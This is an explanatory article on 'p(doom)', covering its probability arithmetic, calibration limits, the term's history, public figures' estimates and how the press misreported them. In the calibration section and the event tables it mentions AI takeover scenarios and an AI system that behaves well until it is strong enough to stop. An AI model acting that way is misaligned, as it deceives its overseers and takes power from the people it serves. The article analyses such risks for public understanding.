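# The probability of doom from AI: what a single figure means, and how to report the conditions and pathways behind it

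## What p(doom) is and where it came from

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI researchers, executives and forecasters usually give it as a percentage, and their figures range from less than 0.01% to near certainty.

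Someone who says "my p(doom) is 10 percent" is reporting a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A credence is different from a frequency, which comes from counting cases. An insurer can calculate how often houses burn by dividing the number that burned last year by the total number of houses. P(doom) can't be calculated this way because we have no record of civilizations that built advanced AI and how many of them died of it.

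A p(doom) figure is usually a guess rather than the output of a model. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes it as a best guess and adds that no scientific method exists for working out the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". His own estimate is 10 to 20 percent. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its authors reposted in October 2026, criticizes these estimates for having no validated model or method behind them, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast that reaches a policymaker. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the term but grants most of this. It describes people as mixing a model or two with intuition,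 and its author doubts that anyone has a purely mathematical model of doom. Critics and defenders therefore largely agree on where the numbers come from, but disagree about whether such guesses are useful.

### The arithmetic

A guess still has to fit with a person's other guesses, and a few rules of probability govern the fit.

A person with a p(doom) of 10 percent expects catastrophe in 10 of 100 equally likely futures. The odds of catastrophe are the ratio of those 10 futures to the other 90, or 1 to 9. In general, a probability of p equals odds of p/(1 − p), and odds of o equal a probability of o/(1 + o). Odds are the better guide near 0 and 100 percent. A one-point rise from 50 to 51 percent barely changes the odds, from 1 to 1 to about 1.04 to 1, while a one-point rise from 98 to 99 percent roughly doubles them, from 49 to 1 to 99 to 1.

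Now suppose that superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, arrives before 2100 in 40 of the 100 futures, and that catastrophe follows in 10 of those 40. The conditional probability of catastrophe given superintelligence is 10 out of 40, or 25 percent. In symbols, with D for doom and S for superintelligence:

P(D | S) = P(D and S) / P(S) = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25

Rearranging gives the multiplication rule:

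P(D and S) = P(S) × P(D | S) = 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

Two people can agree on how dangerous superintelligence would be and still have p(doom) figures that differ threefold. If both put the chance of doom at 25 percent given superintelligence, but one thinks superintelligence is 20 percent likely and the other 60 percent, their figures are 5 and 15 percent. For this reason, a commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay Isaac King published in January 2024, wanted to replace p(doom) with two terms, p(AGI) and p(doom | AGI), where AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in all areas.

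In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20 percent and gave some of the estimates behind that figure. They included a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. If the second estimate is conditional on the first event, the two multiply to more than 25 percent. Reaching 20 percent requires another factor below 0.8, presumably the chance that the attack succeeds.

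Superintelligence is only one way for things to go wrong. In the other 60 futures, weaker AI might still help somebody engineer a pandemic. Say that catastrophe happens in 3 of those 60, or 5 percent. The rule of total probability adds up the cases, weighting each conditional risk by the chance of its condition:

P(D) = P(S) × P(D | S) + P(not S) × P(D | not S) = 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.13

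The rule works only if the cases exclude one another and together cover every possibility. "Superintelligence" and "no superintelligence" meet both conditions, but "misuse" and "loss of control" may overlap or leave out other possibilities.

The person in this example has three figures: a 25 percent chance that superintelligence ends badly if it comes, a 10 percent chance that it comes and ends badly, and a 13 percent chance of catastrophe from AI by any route. The figures are consistent with each other, and the person could honestly give any of them as their p(doom).

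### Calibration, and why nobody can check it here

Credences can be consistent and still be poor. The usual test is calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance should happen. If a weather forecaster announces a 10 percent chance of rain on 200 days, it should rain on about 20 of them. A single rainy day is almost no evidence of whether the forecaster is well calibrated.

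The psychologist Philip Tetlock built his research on forecasting around this kind of record-keeping. As Harford (2026) retells it in *The problem with P(doom)*, the method is to tie the forecast to something objective, set a deadline and wait. Harford drily calls the waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone dies. Calibration has to be judged over many events, and this is only one. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Some existential catastrophes would leave survivors, such as a takeover in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Those survivors could work out who had been right, but it would be too late to use the answer. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat the impossibility of learning from failure as part of what makes a risk existential.

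If the deadline passes and everyone is fine, that is some evidence about whose estimate was better, but it does little to separate the low estimates. Someone who put the probability of doom at 1 percent gave survival a 99 percent chance, and someone who put it at 10 percent gave survival a 90 percent chance, so both expected it. Survival counts much more against someone who estimated 95 percent and so gave survival only a 5 percent chance.

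Scoring rules have the same problem. The Brier score, a common one, penalizes a forecaster by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the world survives, a forecast of 10 percent gets a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of zero gets none. If the world ends, the penalties are 0.81 and 1, but nobody will be left to record them. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* draws the cynical conclusion that a forecaster who always answers zero will top the leaderboard. Bets fail too, because a ticket that pays out only if the world ends is worth nothing, whatever its owner believes. A sceptic can instead pay the pessimist now in return for a larger repayment later if the world is still here. Both sides then have a reason to trade, but the terms will also depend on interest rates and on how much the pessimist values spending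 the money early.

*How to define p(doom) and why it matters* defines p(doom) through a thought experiment. A genie offers to spin a wheel that lands on "lose" with probability *p* and on "win" otherwise, and the result decides the fate of the world. A person can accept the spin or let history run. At *p* = 0 everybody should accept, and at *p* = 1 nobody should. The person's p(doom) is the value of *p* at which they switch from accepting to refusing.

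This is a good definition if two conditions hold. The wheel must settle only whether AI causes a catastrophe, or the answer will also include the risk of nuclear war. And "win" must be no better than the ordinary future in which AI doesn't ruin everything. Suppose someone's credence in doom is 10 percent, and they value doom at zero and an ordinary surviving future at 80 percent of the genie's "win". Letting history run is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of a win to them, so they should accept the wheel at any *p* below 28 percent, nearly three times their actual credence. Even when both conditions hold, the wheel can't show whether a person's belief is well founded, only what it is.

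Estimates of p(doom) can be checked indirectly, to a degree. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project whose members include Tetlock, in which AI forecasters predict harms from AI. The harms range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The forecasters currently give the largest harm a probability of less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. The smaller harms can be observed, so the forecasters can build a track record on them. How useful that record is for judging forecasts of extinction depends on whether large disasters have the same causes as small ones. They plausibly do for an AI-assisted pandemic. But an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so would not first cause thousand-death accidents on which forecasters could be scored.

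### From a comment thread to the dictionary

The earliest known use of the term is in a LessWrong comment from 25 May 2009, in which the programmer Tim Tyler asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. He suspected attention-seeking, and pointed to the Doomsday Clock and to the astronomer Martin Rees, whose book *Our Final Century* had mentioned a probability of one half. Tyler meant the end of the world in general, not AI in particular. The thread already contained an argument about whether anyone can check these numbers. Another commenter objected that the world's not having ended is no evidence, presumably because nobody could be around to observe the alternative.

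For years p(doom) was shorthand among LessWrong readers and AI researchers. L'Express, a French-language Canadian newspaper, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, with popularizing it. The term spread after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and prominent scientists began to voice alarm. In July, the philosopher Eisikovits (2023) wrote in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* that executives and safety researchers had been offering P(doom) predictions for months. That December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) introduced it as a morbid question going around the tech industry.

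Surveys also produced such figures. In January 2024, Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported on a poll of more than 2,700 AI researchers. The 5 percent was the median answer to a question about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The mean was 14.4 percent because a minority of high answers raised it without changing the median.

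General readers mostly learned the term in the second week of September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger backed him, putting the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* reported 164.8 million views of Coxon's post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of extinction, and the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) introduced readers to the debate. L'Express later gave Hubinger's figure as a flat 10 percent and attributed it to Coxon. In November Collins Dictionary put "P(doom)" on its list of notable new words. According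 to ABC News' *Collins Dictionary chooses 'mogging' as its 2026 word of the year* (2026), the definition refers to the collapse of human civilization, which people could survive.

### The public figures

Dozens of well-known people now have a p(doom) on record. These eight cover most of the range.

| Person | Figure | Date | What the figure is attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist at Meta | below 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity; "less likely than an asteroid" |
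| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5–50% | October 2026 | depends on the definition of doom; counts cases where humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, or above 50% | June 2024 | the lower figure gives weight to other people's opinions, the higher one doesn't |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | September 2025 | things going "really, really badly" |
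| Holden Karnofsky, former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy | 10–90% | August 2022 | AI takeover, if transformative AI arrives very soon |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | about 50% | April–May 2023 | humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within 10 years of building powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 50% | October 2026 | if somebody creates superintelligence |
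| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% or more | 2024 | the next 100 years |

Yudkowsky's figure is above 95 percent. LeCun's figure is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 10,000 that a catastrophe happens, while 95 percent is equivalent to odds of 19 to 1, which is nearly 200,000 times higher. People who follow the same field and read many of the same papers disagree by this much.

The figures in the second column are answers to different questions, so they shouldn't be averaged or even used to rank people. Irving's 50 percent is conditional on superintelligence. Christiano's figure is conditional on powerful AI and covers much more than extinction, to which he gave only about 20 percent. Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone whose odds of takeover fell outside his range, so the range isn't quite a p(doom).

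Hinton has given two estimates of p(doom). His independent impression, based on his own reasoning alone, is above 50 percent. His all-things-considered view, which allows for the many informed people who worry less, is 10 to 20 percent. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the higher figure and Scribner gives the lower one, both accurately.

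King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several more readings of the term, such as death within 5 to 10 years and death within 80 to 200 years. Anyone who hears a p(doom), or plans to give one, has to decide whether a single figure is enough and, if it isn't, what the speaker should state along with it or in its place.

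## The event, the deadline and the assumptions behind a figure

Comparing two p(doom) figures requires knowing four things about each: what would count as doom, the deadline, the assumptions (such as that somebody builds superintelligence), and whether the figure is the speaker's independent impression or all-things-considered view.

A complete statement might be, "Taking other people's views into account, I put the chance that AI kills everyone before 2050 at 5 percent, and I'm not assuming anything about which systems companies build or laws governments pass." Hardly anyone includes all of this, so listeners fill in the missing parts and often get them wrong.

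### What counts as doom

People use "doom" to mean at least five different events. Each example in the table fits the event in its own row but not the one in the row below.

| Event | Relation to the other events | Example that doesn't fit the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Death of at least 10% of people | Contains the death of most people and extinction | A virus designed with AI kills one person in seven before a vaccine stops it |
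| Death of most people | Lies within the death of 10%; contains extinction | A virus kills 80% of people, and the survivors rebuild |
| Extinction | Lies within the death of most people and within permanent loss of potential | A cult uses AI to make a pathogen that kills everyone, and no AI system ever holds power |
| AI takeover | Overlaps with the three events above; usually lies within permanent loss of potential | AI systems seize power permanently and against people's wishes, but people flourish under them |
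| Permanent loss of potential | Contains extinction and usually AI takeover | (Last row.) A human dictator uses AI surveillance to secure a brutal regime that nobody can ever overthrow |

If one event can happen only when another does, it can't be more probable than the other, as long as the deadline and the assumptions are the same. Someone who gives extinction 5 percent must give the death of most people at least 5 percent. No such rule connects takeover with mass death, because either can happen without the other. Suppose two people both put AI takeover at 60 percent and extinction at 4 percent. If one of them uses "doom" for takeover and the other uses it for extinction, they will report 60 and 4 percent even though they agree on the probability of both events.

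The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which announces AIRO, the AI forecasting project that Harford describes, lists separate questions for a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population and for human disempowerment. Many speakers run such events together. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, gave odds of about one in three that advanced AI causes human extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilization, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026). For an either-or event the rule is:

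P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Turner's total therefore means that his probability of extinction could be anywhere from zero to one in three. He could think extinction very unlikely and derailment quite likely, or the reverse.

A definition of the event should also cover how large a part AI must play in causing it. If generals trusted a faulty AI warning system and started a nuclear war, Scott Aaronson would include it, because he counts cases where humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. A forecaster who counts only catastrophes with AI as the proximate cause, as on the AIRO dashboard, might leave it out.

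Permanent loss of potential is the hardest of the five to define, because people disagree about which futures are worth having. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* pointed out that most people would consider a painless end to everything of value an existential catastrophe, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, would consider it the best possible outcome. The commenter preferred measurable events, such as a given fall in population, economic output or an index of democracy. Forecasters could agree on whether those had happened, though a population count would miss a takeover that killed nobody.

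### Deadlines and assumptions

Moving a deadline later can only raise the probability of an event or leave it unchanged. If the risk is a constant *h* per year, the probability of catastrophe within *n* years is:

P(doom within *n* years) = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

A constant risk of 1 percent a year comes to 9.6 percent over ten years, about 52 percent by 2100 and more than 99 percent over 500 years. A p(doom) with no deadline is therefore close to meaningless unless the speaker expects the danger to pass. Isaac King notes in his essay that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term to mean the chance that AI ever kills us.

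Few people expect a constant risk, though. One commenter replied to King that in some classic scenarios, where the first AGI rapidly becomes superintelligent and overpowers everyone, nearly all the danger falls in the few years after AGI arrives. The exact deadline makes little difference once it is past those years. But someone who thinks that language models will never become AGI, and that real AGI will be hard to control when it comes, could give a very low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

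Assumptions can change a figure just as much. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) give about an even chance of AI takeover if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Repeating the figure without that condition changes the claim, since Christiano hopes people will be more careful.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has put the probability of doom at 50 percent both with and without a condition. His October 2026 figure assumes that somebody creates superintelligence. In Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language article that draws on a report in the Express, he puts the chance that everyone dies as a result of superintelligence at about 50 percent and states no condition. The two figures match only if he is certain that somebody will create superintelligence.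 If he thought that was 80 percent likely, a 50 percent chance of doom given superintelligence would mean a 40 percent chance overall.

In the Glavred remarks, Irving also says the deaths would result mainly from actions over the next few years to a decade. That period covers the actions and is easily mistaken for a deadline for the deaths, which could come later. He says he used to answer "10 to 90 percent" because he couldn't be more exact, but then decided that the honest course was to give the middle of the range. He doesn't expect his figure to leave that range until humanity has either survived or failed to.

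### Hinton's two views

Geoffrey Hinton gave two figures at a question-and-answer session in June 2024 with METR, an organization that tests AI models. His independent impression was above 50 percent, but he said he doesn't usually mention that figure because other people think the risk is lower. His all-things-considered figure was 10 to 20 percent. The lower figure is better for knowing how he would bet, and the higher one for finding out where his own reasoning leads.

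Averaging people's all-things-considered views, rather than their independent impressions, can count one person's opinion several times. Three researchers might have independent impressions of 50, 5 and 5 percent, which average 20 percent. If the one at 50 percent is famous, the other two might each move halfway towards that figure, to 27.5 percent. The average would then rise to 35 percent without new evidence, because the famous researcher's opinion would also be included in the other two figures.

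Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent has also circulated with different events and deadlines. TechSpot quotes him giving it as the chance that AI systems "will take over" and calling it a wild guess. Axios gives the same range for human extinction with no deadline, and The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives it for extinction within three decades. Both events could have a probability in that range, but if extinction came only through takeover, the chance that a takeover would kill everyone would have to be at least 50 percent. Hinton may believe this, but his remark about takeover is not evidence that he does.

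In September 2026 he added a shorter deadline. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to make such an estimate. This is weaker than giving 10 percent as his own p(doom), because a person can find 10 percent reasonable while believing 5 or 20.

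### Evan Hubinger's "over 10 percent"

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was more exact than most. Replying to Jacob Coxon's resignation post on X, he agreed that AI "could kill all humans" and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The event is extinction and the deadline is about September 2036. He states no condition. He gives only a lower bound, so his post is consistent with a credence of 11 percent or 80 percent.

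His wording is ambiguous in two ways. Readers have sensibly taken "it" to mean the chance that AI kills everyone, though it could literally mean the chance that AI becomes *able* to. Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, correctly reported that the figure was his own and that Anthropic had not adopted it, but "personally" leaves it unclear whether he has allowed for the views of people who worry less. The figure could therefore be either an independent impression or an all-things-considered view.

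Several outlets reported the post accurately. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the event, the deadline and the "more than". GDN Online also kept all three, and added that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low and had not explained how AI would wipe people out.

Other reports dropped the "over" from "over 10 percent". The headline of Maxwell (2026) is *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. In a PBS NewsHour transcript on the website of the broadcaster TPT, the presenter Geoff Bennett says "roughly 10 percent", apparently referring to Coxon. Someone whose real credence is 40 percent could truthfully say "over 10 percent" but not "roughly 10 percent".

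Maxwell's opening sentence also adds an assumption by giving the 10 percent as the risk "without proper safeguards". That condition appears nowhere in the post, which she quotes in full further down. She may have inferred it from Hubinger's remark that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence, but he offers that remark as background and doesn't limit his estimate to futures without such a plan. The added words make the claim milder, because Hubinger's "over 10 percent" already includes futures in which somebody works out how to make AI safe. If proper safeguards had a 50 percent chance of being in place and removed the danger completely, a 10 percent risk without them would be a total risk of 5 percent.

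Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post correctly but a few lines later describes it as a greater than 10 percent chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Even if "by 2030" means the end of that year, this shortens the period from ten years to a little over four. If the risk were spread evenly, 10 percent over a decade would be about 1 percent a year and only 4.4 percent by the end of 2030. A 10 percent risk by then would mean about 2.4 percent a year, or 22 percent over the full decade. Hubinger worries about future systems that improve themselves, so he may well place less of the risk before 2030 than an even spread would.

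The 2030 deadline probably came from Coxon. He warned in a post, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability, and "could" could mean any probability above zero. Axios blurred the dates by opening with three Anthropic researchers who warn that AI could destroy humans "this decade", although Hubinger had written "the next decade". The third researcher, Samuel Marks, also gave no percentage. He wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years.

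The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined the two posts into a claim that neither man had made. The number is Hubinger's, without the "over", and the deadline and the name are Coxon's. The summary at the top of the article correctly gives Hubinger's estimate as above 10 percent within the next decade. L'Express also named Coxon but kept the ten-year deadline.

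### Dario Amodei's 25 percent

At a summit in September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". He didn't specify an event or a deadline. Axios defined p(doom) for its readers as the chance that AI "destroys humanity", but Amodei hadn't given that definition himself.

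The split between 25 and 75 percent is a reason to doubt that he meant extinction alone. The two figures add up to 100, which leaves no probability for a future that is merely disappointing, or for one in which a few people use AI to rule everyone else. Either he thinks such futures have almost no chance, or he was dividing the possibilities roughly into good and bad. The second seems much more likely for an answer given on stage.

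Other outlets defined the event in their own ways. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took the phrase to cover threats to societal systems and badly misused AI as well as existential risks. Windows Central linked the 25 percent to job losses in its title and to AI "dooming us all" in its text.

In its AIRO announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute writes that Amodei has estimated a 25 percent chance of "human extinction" within "the next few decades", and links to the Axios article. Neither the extinction nor the decades are in his quoted answer. The institute then contrasts his figure with the 2 percent chance that its expert panel gives an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. This makes Amodei look more than twelve times as pessimistic as the experts, and about an event at least as extreme. He may well be more pessimistic, but the comparison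 can't show by how much, because his 25 percent could include outcomes that their 2 percent excludes, such as a permanent dictatorship that killed few people.

### One term or many

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King argues that the term's many readings also hide why people disagree. Two people may disagree about whether language models can become AGI, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, or how hard superintelligence would be to align. If they only exchange p(doom) figures, they may never find out where they disagree. They can even give the same figure for different reasons, if one thinks AGI is unlikely and the other thinks it will be easy to align.

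He also complains that p(doom) has become a badge of membership for people who worry about AI, which makes it easy to mock and tempts insiders to give high figures. He advises describing the exact event to anyone who understands probability and using ordinary language with everyone else.

One reply is that a speaker can define the term when using it. Economists keep the word "unemployment", which also has several definitions, and say which one they mean. King himself accepts that a single term is useful when everyone agrees on what it means. The LessWrong post that defines p(doom) by a genie's wheel keeps the term and gives it one definition.

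The September reports support King's point about ambiguity but not King's proposed solution. Hubinger's post doesn't use the term p(doom). He described the event in plain words and gave a deadline, much as King recommends, but journalists still changed his number, deadline and name. Amodei also disliked the term, and the words he chose instead were vaguer than "doom". Defining the event helps, with or without the term, because it lets others catch mistakes. Readers can quickly confirm that Hubinger didn't say 2030, but can't work out from Amodei's answer alone how much of his 25 percent is extinction.

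One of King's commenters doubted that splitting p(doom) into the chance of AGI and the chance of doom given AGI would make the estimate better supported. That doubt is fair, because an answer to a well-defined question can still be poorly supported. But readers can't tell whether two estimates conflict unless the question is well defined.

### Three honest answers from one person

Suppose someone imagines 1,000 equally likely futures and sorts them by when superintelligence arrives. Suppose also, for simplicity, that weaker AI never causes a catastrophe and that any takeover or extinction happens in the same period that superintelligence arrives.

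| | Superintelligence within 10 years | Later, but before 2100 | Not before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 100 | 200 | 700 |
| Futures with an AI takeover | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Takeovers in which everyone dies | 30 | 30 | 0 |

A journalist asks for the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. This happens in 30 of the 1,000 futures, so the answer is 3 percent.

A forecaster asks for the chance of an AI takeover before 2100, whether or not anyone dies. The table has 50 + 70 = 120 such futures out of 1,000, or 12 percent.

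An alignment researcher asks how likely a takeover is if somebody builds superintelligence before 2100. Only the 300 futures with superintelligence are relevant to this question, and a takeover happens in 120 of them, so the probability is 40 percent.

All three answers follow from the same beliefs. A newspaper that printed the 40 percent as the chance of human extinction within a decade would overstate this person's estimate more than thirteenfold.

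## Arguments for and against one overall number

People disagree about whether a single overall probability is worth asking for, even when the speaker has stated the event, the deadline and the assumptions. The critics include some who think doom is likely and some who think the estimates are worthless.

### The case for a total

A government that divides money among several dangers needs a rough estimate of how likely each is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a billion dollars would remove either a hundredth of the risk from AI or half the risk from asteroids. If the AI risk is 5 percent and the asteroid risk is 0.01 percent, spending the money on AI lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.005 for asteroids. If the AI risk is only 0.1 percent, spending the money on AI lowers the chance by 0.001 points, and asteroids become the better choice. The decision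 depends on the total risk from each danger as well as on how much of it the money would remove.

A total also helps people catch contradictions in their own beliefs. Someone might give a p(doom) of 5 percent, but put the chance of superintelligence before 2100 at 50 percent and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives at 40 percent. The last two figures imply a total of at least 20 percent, so at least one of the three estimates has to change. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post that collects complaints about the term, wants critics to answer this point. Another commenter there distrusts such arithmetic, arguing that a number only summarizes a person's thinking, like the concluding sentence of an essay, and that nobody improves an essay by working on the grammar of its conclusion. But comparing a total with a person's other estimates is more like checking whether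 the conclusion follows from the essay.

The usual alternative to a number is a phrase such as "serious risk", which people understand in very different ways. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly for this reason. Hickman cites a test in which Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to various common phrases.

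Numbers can be misunderstood too. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Her use of the word bewildered experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve it for figures about a thousand times lower. But the example also partly supports giving a number, because without one nobody would have known how much risk Khan had in mind.

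Liron Shapira, who asks guests for their p(doom) on his show *Doom Debates*, agrees that arguing over 30 or 70 percent would be a waste of time if everyone's figure lay between 10 and 90 percent. But he says more than a third of his guests either reject that range, sometimes with figures like 0.1 percent, or get stuck on whether such a probability makes sense. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark's figure was above 90 percent and Ball's was below 0.1 percent. Shapira thinks this gap explains most of their disagreement about policy. It may, but views on policy could also affect the figures, if people who dislike regulation are quicker to accept arguments that the risk is small.

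*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a LessWrong post, recommends asking people for their p(doom) to decide which conversation to have with them. If an AI company employee answered 80 percent, the author would discuss what people in that position should do. If the employee answered below 1 percent, the author would explain the basic arguments, assuming the employee probably doesn't know them.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for that assumption. Of the 111 AI experts who answered the survey, the least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. However, only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and people who find the subject silly may not read about it.

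A forecaster can be well informed and still give a low figure. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with accurate records on short-range questions, and paid them to persuade one another. After months of debate, the superforecasters' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, while the AI experts' median was 3 percent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds.

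### Yudkowsky's objections, and some others

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks doom is very likely, but he wishes people would stop using the term p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his five objections.

One critic of a single overall number wants probabilities conditional on what people do, because an overall number mixes the danger of the technology with a guess about how humanity will respond. Most defenders of such a number accept this. One commenter thinks it is reasonable to ask about the chance of AI takeover, but says most of the figures he uses are conditional on a strategy for reducing the risk.

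Like King, Yudkowsky objects that people with the same number can have very different pictures of the future. Harford gives the example of planners at a mainframe maker who forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Their forecast could have been perfect and still have misled the company. Defenders reply that p(doom) is an opening question and that "why?" should come next.

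His third complaint is that people's intuitions about doom are at best rough log-odds, and that forcing them into numbers may distort them. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so each tenfold change in the odds is one step of equal size. Someone who feels that the odds are about 1 to 9, give or take one step, could have a credence anywhere from 1 to 53 percent. Reporting a range accounts for that roughness. Psychologists would have to test whether putting a number on a belief makes it harder to think about, and neither side in the thread offers evidence.

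Yudkowsky adds that most people have never had the calibration training that would make their number meaningful. The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem when it surveyed the public alongside its tournament. People who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, a gap like that between 5 percent and 1 in 20 million. An institute employee wrote in the comments under its announcement that the size of the effect had surprised the staff.

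The switch to odds may not have been the only cause. One commenter thought the many very unlikely events given as examples would have influenced people more. The institute could separate the two effects by testing each format with both common and rare examples. Either way, an estimate that moves this far when the question changes is very weak evidence of what the person believed beforehand.

The employee expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's experts, who mostly had views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a weaker effect could still be large. Even a thousandfold effect would lower the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to about 1 in 260,000.

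The fifth objection is that people use p(doom) as a social label, like "some sort of weird astrological sign". *In partial defence of p(doom)* largely concedes this and doesn't recommend spreading the term further. But people could come to use any well-known measure of worry about AI in the same way.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction than for their probability of doom. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 50, 10 or 1 percent. Answering the second question requires a probability of doom, so his alternative still depends on the kind of figure it would replace.

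Another critic of the term thinks it encourages fatalism. If a husband tells his wife that he sees an 8 percent chance of divorce within five years, she may take it as a sign that he is less committed, which may raise the chance. Similarly, a national leader who calls an AI race inevitable gives other countries a reason to race. Some people give a low p(doom) because they expect humanity to take the danger seriously and slow down, but listeners will probably conclude that slowing down is unnecessary.

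The usual reply is that people can have beliefs about things they influence, and that hardly anyone can change the risk of extinction by more than a tiny amount. This answer works for most people but not for a president or the head of an AI company, who should say what their figure assumes about their own decisions. The critic also warns about vagueness and about double counting when people average one another's figures.

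Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom). He said that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that asking for numbers off the cuff makes them seem more important than they are. He could have expressed his uncertainty with a wide range, but people would still have treated a range given on the spot as his official p(doom).

### When the same total describes different futures

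The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show how different beliefs can produce nearly the same figure. Their model has four probabilities:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂ is the chance that it takes over, if it arrives.
- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing, if it takes over.
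- p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at first is not corrigible, meaning that it can't correct those goals when they later turn out to be harmful.

Doom can come from bad goals at the start or from goals that go wrong later:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The table uses three of their illustrative sets of probabilities. The bottom three rows follow from the top four.

| | Even odds throughout | Takeover unlikely | Takeover likely, good goals likely |
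|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| p₂ | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| p₃ | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| p₄ | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Doom | 18.75% | 19.5% | 15.2% |
| No AI takeover | 75% | 70% | 20% |
| Humanity thrives under AI rule | 6.25% | 10.5% | 64.8% |

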